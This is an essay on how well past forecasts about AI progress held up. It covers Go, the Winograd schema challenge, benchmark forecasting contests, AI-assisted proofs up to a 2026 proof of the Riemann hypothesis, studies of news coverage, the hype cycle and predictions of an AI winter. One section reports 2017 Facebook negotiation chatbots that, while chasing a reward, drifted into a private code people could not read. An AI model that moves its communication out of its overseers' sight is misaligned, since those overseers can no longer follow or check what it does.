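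Coulom's ten-year forecast was therefore about eight years too long. He could not have known about the most relevant evidence, which appeared seven months later. In December 2014, researchers including some from DeepMind described a network that chose moves without any search and beat an older Go program in 97 percent of games. That result made a ten-year forecast harder to justify in 2015.

Hsu predicted the date correctly, but he expected the machine to win by brute force, as Deep Blue did, whereas AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. The evidence is only a few quotations with no probabilities, so it would be unfair to say that Go experts as a group were badly wrong.

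### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 the Canadian researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pronouns. Its best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to identify what is too large, in this case the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after a computer scientist who had used a similar pair in 1972.

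A program sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, will be right only half the time. People score about 95 percent. They seem to rely on knowing that things don't fit into containers smaller than themselves, and Levesque thought a program would need this kind of knowledge too.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered the only Winograd contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58 percent. Its 60 questions were ordinary pronoun puzzles, many of them from children's books, which the organisers used as a qualifying round for the real schemas. In 2018, programs built on BERT, a new language model from Google, did no better on a version of the test than a program that always gave the most common answer.

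Scores then rose sharply. In May 2019 Kocijan and other researchers reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent. Both teams gave a language model extra training on similar pronoun questions.

This was fast, but it is hard to say how much sooner it came than people had forecast. Kocijan and colleagues recall that the task had seemed far beyond the technology of the day, but that is not a dated forecast. At least one researcher, Ed Hovy, had expected it to be solved, saying in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he got the 72.5 percent.

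### Did the programs understand the sentences?

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that programs beat the test without acquiring common sense. Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, had a stake in the question. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to build the test, and Marcus, a psychologist, has long doubted that language models understand language.

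They had some evidence for this. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easy to solve by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can pick the roof from that pattern alone. Another team tightened the scoring and removed such clues, and the models' scores dropped significantly. But that team tested only models with extra training on pronoun questions, so its result is weak evidence about later models without that training.

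Other people had raised the designers' objection to the test before any program could pass it, which weakens the charge that the designers changed their standard once programs passed. Levesque had earlier called the test difficult to game, and the designers later dismissed it. But in February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one puzzle "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

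The designers admit they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same. They suggested it would be better to test whether a program could read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from written instructions. Language models now do both every day, though they make errors.

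### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The forecasts about mathematics are easier to judge. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered forecasters on the platform Hypermind $5,000 in prizes per benchmark to predict the best published scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, which consists of school competition problems that require a worked-out answer rather than a multiple-choice selection. The best score at the time was 6.9 percent. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

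| Benchmark | What the program has to do | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Label pictures that someone has altered to fool it | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results fell far out in the tails. Their forecasts had not been unusually cautious. Steinhardt had thought their estimate of about 52 percent on MATH by June 2025 was surprisingly high. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3 percent.

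The size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model named Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was still about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the coincidence affects only the score for 2022. The forecasters had still expected such a result in 2025, three years later than it came.

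Forecasters did much better after seeing one jump in scores. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the score on MATH reached 69.6 percent, slightly below what he had expected, and that the combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly more accurate than his. In the first round of another tournament, mostly before taking account of Minerva, experienced general forecasters were 95 percent sure that the score in 2024 would be no higher than 55 percent. By early 2025 a model had scored 97.3 percent on a 500-problem sample of the benchmark.

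### What AI had proved by late 2026

By 2026 AI had moved beyond competition problems, which have known answers, to problems that nobody had solved. In January the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited that forecast within months, after dozens of AI-proved theorems had put it in doubt. In May a model from OpenAI settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this run as the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

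The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is another of the seven. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, which have a "real" and an "imaginary" part. The points where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these zeros have a real part of exactly one half, so on a graph they lie on a single vertical line.

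AI progress on the Riemann hypothesis came in three steps. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, one of which proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement that every zero lies within a fixed distance of the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

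After the August result, the number theorist James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that there was "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the hypothesis. Even a figure of 100 percent would have allowed a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros. Maynard may well have been right, because the November proof took a different route, which Alpöge describes as descended from a known argument about a simpler version of the problem. But the proof came within three months of his remark, so anyone who took him to mean that a proof was far off was wrong.

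### How mathematicians checked the proof

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to check by reading. Even a computer check can go wrong if, for example, the code proves a slightly different statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what volunteers did to rule out such errors.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already examined for Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the result. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the same tests within hours, and his *Verification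 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

It is less clear how much of the proof to credit to AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but pointed out that a very talented mathematician had guided the work over several months. Alpöge also wrote, however, that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Marcus added that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but two days after its release was too early to judge, and Alpöge's account mentions several. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, which should make these techniques easier to study.

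### What forecasters had said about the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, the typical Metaculus forecast for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and by November it had moved to 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users had not updated their answers, so an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recounts that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof.

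The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. That forecast is easier to defend, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson fared best. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

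Some people concluded that the problem must have been easier than it looked. Häggström calls this "mostly cope" and quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepted the point but replied that finding much better AI methods might also be easier than expected. The objection also hardly excuses the forecasters, because judging the problem's difficulty was part of their job.

### Why the forecasts were too low

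Most of these forecasters seem to have assumed that progress would continue at about its recent rate. That assumption works when a program improves a little each year, but scores on a new benchmark often stay near zero and then jump. One reader of Steinhardt's first report cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. If the forecasters had looked at a few dozen such histories in 2021, they would probably have given a wider range for MATH.

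Like the researchers in the 2016 survey, they seem to have assumed that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. The Winograd test's designers made a subtler version of this mistake. Pronouns are easy for people, but the designers misjudged which abilities a machine would need to understand them.

Many people underrated what more data and computing power would do. In 2019, GPT-2, an early language model, could not reliably count past five. Scott Alexander guessed that a similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add large numbers by noticing the pattern in the text. Häggström rightly quotes this as striking foresight, though Alexander did not say when it would happen.

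Scale was rarely the only cause. Minerva was a very large model, but Google had also trained it on scientific papers and had it solve each problem many times and choose the most common answer. Without the repeated attempts, it would have scored about 34 percent. Steinhardt attributed the following year's improvement on MMLU mainly to scale, but much of the improvement on MATH seemed to come from training a model on step-by-step solutions.

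### Abilities that did not come early

A fair test of forecasters needs tasks chosen beforehand, because picking successes after the event can easily make them look timid. Steinhardt's four benchmarks were chosen in advance, and progress was faster than forecast on three and slower on one. The 2016 survey's milestones were also chosen in advance, but the results are much more mixed. For example, robots could not fold laundry by the forecast date, and driverless cars were years late.

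Even for Go, a small change to the task changes the result. The survey also asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only about 50,000 games, as many as a person plays in a lifetime. The median answer was 2024 or 2025. No program had done it when Alexander graded the list in 2023, and in the 2022 survey the forecast had moved to 2032.

Most of the early successes came in areas with a huge supply of examples or practice games and an easy way to check answers. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times, and a computer can check a proof in Lean without human help. A household robot has far fewer recordings to learn from and can practise only as fast as its arms move, and a person has to judge whether it has folded a shirt properly. Marcus similarly argues that tools like Lean will do little for business or robotics.

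This explanation was also made after the fact, and it does not fit every case. Adversarial CIFAR-10 has plenty of training images and a computer can check the answers instantly, yet it was the only benchmark in Steinhardt's contest where progress fell short of the forecast.

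## Studies of news coverage

Most people heard about AI's prospects from the news, not from technical papers or surveys of researchers. Academics who studied this coverage found that in the 2010s it was more often optimistic than pessimistic, and that companies supplied many of its subjects and sources. But the academics rarely checked whether the reported claims were true, and an enthusiastic story can be accurate. For example, John Markoff wrote two enthusiastic front-page stories for The New York Times, in 2012 and 2013, and one has held up much better than the other.

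### Two front-page stories

Markoff's November 2012 story included the phrase "promise of machines that converse with humans", but it mostly described deep-learning results that researchers had already measured. He reported that a Swiss program had correctly identified 99.46 percent of a set of German traffic signs, while the best of 32 people managed 99.22 percent. Hinton's students had won a contest sponsored by Merck to predict which molecules would make effective drugs. In Tianjin, China, a computer had transcribed a lecture by Microsoft's Richard Rashid, translated it into Mandarin and spoken it in an imitation of his voice.

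Markoff quoted Rashid, Hinton, Yann LeCun and the head of the company that ran the Merck contest. All four stood to gain from interest in deep learning, and he quoted no sceptic. But he reminded readers of the "A.I. winter", and Rashid admitted that his software still got one word in seven or eight wrong.

Thirteen months later, Markoff's *Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience* (2013) described neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells. An ordinary processor follows written instructions and fetches data from a separate memory. A neuromorphic chip has many small units joined by connections of different strengths. Signals passing through the chip change those strengths, so it adjusts itself as it works. Markoff wrote that computers had "entered the age when they are able to learn from their own mistakes".

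Markoff again quoted four people from the field he was describing. The strongest caution came from Kwabena Boahen of Stanford, who said of how the brain works, "We have no clue." Markoff also wrote that a thinking or conscious computer was still far off. Gary Marcus was not satisfied and replied within days in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014).

| Claim | Year | What happened |
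|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition will improve with more data | 2012 | True; in 2017 Microsoft reported errors in about one word in twenty on a standard test |
| Neural networks will improve as they get bigger and faster | 2012 | True so far, most clearly for large language models |
| Deep learning offers the promise of machines that drive cars | 2012 | A driverless taxi service opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
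| Qualcomm will release a commercial brainlike chip in 2014 | 2013 | Apparently missed; by 2015 Qualcomm was using the chip's name, Zeroth, for software on its ordinary phone chips |
| The new chips could make the term "computer crash" obsolete | 2013 | False |
| The new approach will lead to machines that see, speak and listen | 2013 | Such machines arrived within about a decade, but mostly on other kinds of chip |

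Hinton made the prediction about bigger networks, telling Markoff that researchers just had to "keep making it bigger and faster, and it will get better". This may be the best forecast in either story.

Many of the abilities predicted in the 2013 story arrived, but they came mainly from deep learning on graphics processors, not from the brain-inspired chips it described. Most of these networks learn during training and then stay fixed while people use them. IBM has kept working on brain-inspired chips. Dharmendra Modha, the IBM scientist in the story, reposted it on his website as *Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience* (Modha, 2014), and the site now lists a paper on running language models on a later chip, NorthPole.

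A careful reader could have seen at the time that in 2012 Markoff was describing a method that had just won several contests, while in 2013 he was describing a product that nobody could yet buy.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on every article the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, 15 cents to rate each paragraph.

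Three workers read each paragraph, scored its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears it mentioned. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs that had little to do with AI and averaged the remaining scores for each article. They classed an article as optimistic if its average was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. An article with a single paragraph scored 4, 4 and 2 therefore counted as optimistic, as did one with a paragraph scored 5 by all three workers.

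Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. AI's share of the newspaper grew rapidly from late 2009, and both kinds of article increased together. Fast and Horvitz did not know why coverage grew, but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting Horvitz had helped to lead on AI's long-term future.

The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s. Worries about ethics and jobs also became more common, as did hopes for health care and education. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988. They rose a little again near the end of the period, often because writers were recalling earlier disappointments.

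These theme counts are rough, because a paragraph counted toward a theme if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs marked for military uses of AI, about one in five did not belong.

Some later researchers have misreported the study. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, write that it revealed a shift from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting. The study found that particular worries had grown, but that most articles were optimistic throughout the period. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) correctly summarises it as showing a consistently optimistic tone.

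Even when summarised correctly, the balance of optimistic and pessimistic articles is a poor measure of hype. An article warning that robots will soon escape human control would count as pessimistic, yet it may greatly overstate what AI can do. An optimistic article about a working speech recogniser may not exaggerate at all.

### Where the stories came from

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined the sources rather than the tone of 760 articles from eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, which ranged from running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). People from industry made up 33 percent of the sources, almost twice the share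 from universities.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a Canadian study that found newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A few reporters can strongly affect the results of such studies. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a sample of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets, more than 200 of them by one journalist, Cade Metz.

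In a later article, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, the British team argued that news outlets had created the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which they defined as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". Suppose a newspaper reports in separate stories that AI can spot tumours, drive and answer customers' complaints. These are three separate programs, and none can do another's job, but a reader who sees them all called "AI" may imagine a single technology that can do almost anything.

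This criticism seems fair for coverage in 2018, although one language model can now do many unrelated tasks. The criticism is the team's interpretation of the articles, and they did not test what readers believed.

Counts of sources also don't show whether a story was right. Markoff's two stories each quoted four insiders and no sceptic, so they would score the same. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to list the claims in a sample of articles and grade them years later, as Levermore did with the survey milestones. Neither Fast and Horvitz nor the British team tried this.

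### The chatbots that invented a language

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper and a blog post about chatbots that could bargain. Two chatbots had to agree on how to divide a few objects, such as books, hats and balls. They learned from examples of people negotiating, then practised against each other, with a reward for getting a good deal.

This reward did not require normal English. After thousands of conversations, the programs had begun to use words in ways that people would not, which gave them a simple private code. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told the fact-checking site Snopes that this was "not important or particularly surprising." The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so in later experiments it also rewarded correct English.

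The alarming version spread about six weeks later, just after Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about the dangers of AI. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, dates most of the reports to between 30 July and 1 August. The International Business Times asked, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" A headline on the technology site BGR said Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and Quartz quotes it as one of dozens of misleading reports. The Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph ran alarmist stories based on the one blog post from June, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017).

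Lewis said that there had been no panic and that the project had not shut down. The reports had some basis, since the programs had drifted away from English and the researchers had then changed the experiment, but reporters added the fear. They mostly left out a more interesting result. Most people who bargained with one of the programs did not realise that it was not a person, according to a note above a repost of McKay (2017), *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*.

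McKay's article appeared on 31 July and the BBC's correction followed a day later, but people still remember the story. In early 2026, posts by AI programs on a social network called Moltbook caused similar alarm, and a former Facebook researcher compared the two episodes in Kahn's article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

### How far a correction travels

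*An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (Marcus, 2019) compared how widely a false claim and its correction spread. The Economist had published an "interview" with OpenAI's GPT-2 and described the answers as unedited, but a journalist had picked each answer from five for its coherence and humour. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were "more coherent than those of many humans", and later posted a correction. People retweeted the original tweet about 75 times as often as the correction.

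The ratio comes from a single pair of tweets. Corrections are probably less popular than news on any subject, and retweets do not show how many people believed either message. Marcus guessed, without counting, that the ratio was similar for an exaggerated report about a neural network in physics.

The essay is more convincing on how researchers contribute to misleading coverage. In 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, and many viewers concluded that a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle. The network had learned to move the fingers, while a conventional algorithm from 1992 chose which faces to turn. At best, the hand solved 20 percent of fully scrambled cubes. The Washington Post had to correct its report.

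Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, tweeted one judge's fairly kind remarks about an essay by GPT-2. He left out another judge's verdict that the essay "does not fundamentally answer the question".

Marcus recommended asking, of any new result, which humans the system had beaten and whether it would work elsewhere without extensive retraining. The main weakness of the pneumonia detectors of the time was that they transferred poorly to new settings.

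Marcus also had to correct his own essay, removing a paragraph about LeCun after LeCun objected and Marcus found that a Wired headline might have misrepresented LeCun's views. Marcus also complained that the GPT-2 interview made conversational AI seem much closer than it was. ChatGPT appeared three years later, so readers who got that impression were less mistaken than he thought, though it was still false to call the interview "unedited".

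### Coverage in the 2020s

Lilla Vicsek and colleagues studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the early 2020s, during the year before generative AI (programs that produce text or images) became widely known. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that the tone was mostly restrained. Articles seldom mentioned human-level AI or mass unemployment, and usually treated them as exaggerations when they did. The tone was more positive when the only person quoted was a company representative talking about the company's own product, which supports the British team's concern about sources.

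But this cautious coverage left readers badly prepared for ChatGPT. In *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (Corvinus University of Budapest, 2026), Vicsek says that generative AI was technically mature well before 2022 but that the press paid it relatively little attention.

In *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman studied 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. Morals about caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in China, India and the Middle East.

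To check whether this reflected a particular North American distrust of AI, Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 33.1 percent of articles about AI were likely to be negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general negativity of North American coverage, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5 points.

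These figures cannot show how much coverage has changed since Fast and Horvitz's study, because the two teams measured different things. For example, a report about faked election videos is negative in tone even if its writer expects AI to do a lot of good.

Business news about AI is still more often positive than negative. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) judged 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in companies by their headlines and subheadings, and rated 47 percent positive and 21 percent negative. This ratio of a little over two to one is close to the old ratio in the New York Times, though again on a different measure. Trade publications were more positive than other media, and few articles covered companies that did not use AI. The three journalists advised their colleagues to investigate whether the promises made about AI hold up in practice.

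## The hype cycle and the forecasts of an AI winter

Many people who thought AI coverage in the 2010s was too excited expected a crash, because they believed excitement about any new technology ends in one. The best-known version of this belief is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In 2018 several writers warned of another "AI winter", researchers' term since the 1980s for such a collapse. The collapse did not happen, and although some companies gave up on driverless cars, total investment in AI kept growing, apart from a dip in 2022 and 2023.

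### How the curve works

The curve plots public attention to a technology against time. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages:

- **Technology trigger:** a demonstration or press release attracts interest, usually before there is a usable product.
- **Peak of inflated expectations:** press coverage and start-ups multiply, although hardly anyone has adopted the technology and the products work poorly.
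- **Trough of disillusionment:** early trials fail in public, suppliers merge or close, and the press loses interest.
- **Slope of enlightenment:** the surviving suppliers improve their products, and companies learn what the technology is good for.
- **Plateau of productivity:** mainstream use begins, at about 30 percent of the intended users.

Linden and Fenn thought most technologies would follow this path, normally in five to eight years, though some might take two and others twenty.

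Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the hype cycle. Early in the cycle they rely mainly on the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to adoption and performance. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center said in 2014 that the cycle was "not specifically based on data", though he thought the placements often matched the opinions of other well-informed observers.

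The model also allows for so many exceptions that almost any history can fit it. A technology can skip the peak and the trough, disappear into other products, lose to a competitor or stall for years. "Phoenix" technologies keep swinging between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and Linden and Fenn listed AI as one of them. The model can still be tested by checking whether most technologies follow the curve.

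### AI on Gartner's charts

Every August, Gartner publishes a chart of a small selection of emerging technologies. The 2018 chart included 35 out of more than 2,000, according to Gartner (2018).

| Year | Machine learning and deep learning | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not shown | Before the peak |
| 2015 | Machine learning appears, already past the peak | At the peak |
| 2016 | Machine learning at the peak | Near the peak |
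| 2017 | Deep learning appears, at the peak | At the peak |
| 2018 | "Deep neural nets" at the peak; machine learning gone | Two entries, one on each side of the peak |

KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015) noted that machine learning first appeared on the chart already past the peak. A year later, a Gartner analyst told Fortune (2016) that it was at peak hype, which meant it had moved backwards along the curve. By 2018 it had left the chart without passing through the trough. Deep learning arrived at the peak in 2017, five years after Android phones began using it for speech recognition, although Gartner defines the peak as a time when a technology has almost no users.

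In 2018 Gartner also divided "autonomous vehicles" into cars that can drive themselves only under certain conditions, which were heading for the trough, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere, which were still on the way up. The distinction was sensible, but it prevents readers from following a single entry along the curve.

The chart does contain one kind of forecast, the number of years until a technology reaches mainstream use. The Next Web (2017) reported that Gartner expected deep learning to reach it within two years and autonomous vehicles to take more than ten. The forecast for autonomous vehicles looks good so far, and was much better than the carmakers' own dates. The deep learning forecast is hard to grade, because by 2019 most smartphone owners were using deep learning but most companies were not.

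### Do technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including tidal and solar power, they compared their positions on the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to support it with a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports.

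In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the hype cycle charts of emerging technologies. More than 50 of the roughly 200 technologies had appeared in only one year. According to *Worth Reading* (2020), one of his lessons was that nobody noticed some major technologies even when they were becoming mainstream.

In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others become popular without a crash, and six in ten of the technologies that enter the trough never recover. These estimates rely partly on Gartner's placements, so any mistakes in the placements affect them too. If the estimates are roughly right, it is usually wrong to expect a hyped technology to complete the cycle, or one in the trough to recover.

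A recent example is generative AI, which Gartner placed past the peak and on its way into the trough in August 2024, as BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported. Many companies were disappointed with their early projects, but public interest did not wane. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

The hype cycle mostly describes a technology's history after the fact. It's a useful reminder that early enthusiasm often fades, but it gives no way to tell whether enthusiasm has peaked or only paused before rising further.

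### Promises that attract money

Sociologists have studied the effects of promises, as well as whether they come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, argue that expectations help to organise research. Suppose a laboratory announces that a device will work within five years. Investors who believe it put in money, and researchers move to where the money is. Doubtful competitors may join in anyway, because they would lose more by missing a real breakthrough than by chasing a false one. Many companies then adopt the promised date as a deadline, and each company's plans make the others' look more reasonable.

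Driverless cars went through all these steps. After Google's early demonstrations, Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and Ford promised $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017. Gartner (2015) called the vehicles "still embryonic" but treated the carmakers' plans as evidence of progress, describing the movement as a significant advance because all the major carmakers had put driverless cars on their near-term roadmaps.

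Thais describes similar pressure on AI researchers. Investors with plenty of money want quick results, so people benefit from exaggerating how fast and original their work is. For example, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet test in 2015 and used the result in its marketing.

This theory explains why a doubtful promise can attract serious companies, but it can't predict which promises will come true. Deep learning attracted money, staff and competitors much as driverless cars did, and the money bought the data and computing power that improved it.

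### The forecasts of a winter

The most widely read warning was the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski's blog post *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018), which attracted nearly a quarter of a million views. Piekniewski gave three main reasons to expect a collapse.

One piece of evidence was the mood of leading researchers. Andrew Ng posted 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 but only 0.26 in early 2018. This is very weak evidence, since his rate had also halved in 2015 before reaching its highest level in 2016.

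Piekniewski's argument about scale was better. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had about 60 million weights, and he doubted that a network 1,000 times larger would be even 100 times as capable. Image recognition had stopped improving much with extra computing power. He argued that more computation would help only with far more data, which in practice existed only in simulated games.

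His third reason was driverless cars. Tesla had missed its date for a coast-to-coast drive, Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles in California without a person taking over, and an Uber car had just killed a pedestrian.

Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen but impossible to time, though he added that it might come "sooner rather than later". In an October update (*AI winter*, 2018), he argued that hype lags behind reality, so continued enthusiasm did not count against his forecast. That may be true, but this argument and the lack of a date made the forecast very hard to refute.

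The update had good evidence about cars, including a BMW board member's remark that the industry was "more and more nervous that they will waste billions of dollars". Its evidence about research was soon out of date. Piekniewski quoted the programmer François Chollet's view that progress was the slowest in five years, in the same month Google released its language model BERT. He also wrote that AI had not solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but added a correction three days later because OpenAI had solved it.

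*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) relied on history instead. Chauvet saw waves of philosophical criticism peaking around 1958, 1988 and 2018, each after some dramatic successes, and wrote that a form of AI winter "generally follows". But there had been only two earlier waves, and the gap between criticism and winter varied widely. The first funding cuts came about fifteen years after 1958, while the second winter began within a year or so of 1988. The 1958 date is also doubtful, since Hubert Dreyfus, the main critic Chauvet cites for it, published his attack in 1965.

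Other warnings mostly repeated the points about cars and narrow abilities. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) raised concerns about the carmakers' public deadlines. In *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, Fournier-Viger (2018) thought investors expected too much from a method whose biggest successes were limited to areas such as images and speech. Rodney Brooks had predicted that by 2020 the press would start declaring the deep learning era over. Mind Matters (2019) announced in December that researchers at a leading conference had admitted "the end is near", but those it quoted had said only that deep learning learned narrowly and did not seem to suit many of the remaining problems. In mid-2021, Mitchell still thought the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue.

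### What happened to money, papers and abilities

AI start-ups raised $40.4 billion in 2018, according to the 2019 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index Report*, a yearly collection of statistics. Thais reports that private investment in AI was 18 times as high in 2022 as in 2013. But the nearest thing to a winter also began in 2022. The 2023 edition of the Stanford report shows that private investment fell by 27 percent that year, its first annual fall in a decade. It slipped again in 2023, then rose by about 45 percent in 2024, to roughly $150 billion.

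Researchers' interest in the field kept growing. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received 4,856 papers in 2018, about twice as many in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. This growth does not necessarily mean more progress, but it strongly suggests that researchers were not leaving the field.

The argument about scale was the first to fail. Two weeks after Piekniewski's first post, OpenAI published its first GPT language model, with 117 million weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 2,900 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet network. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without separate training for each. Piekniewski was right that bigger networks needed much more data, but he overlooked the text available on the internet.

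His predictions about self-driving cars were much more accurate. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and Ford's partner Argo closed in 2022, so people working at those companies did experience an AI winter.

### Why the 1980s did not repeat

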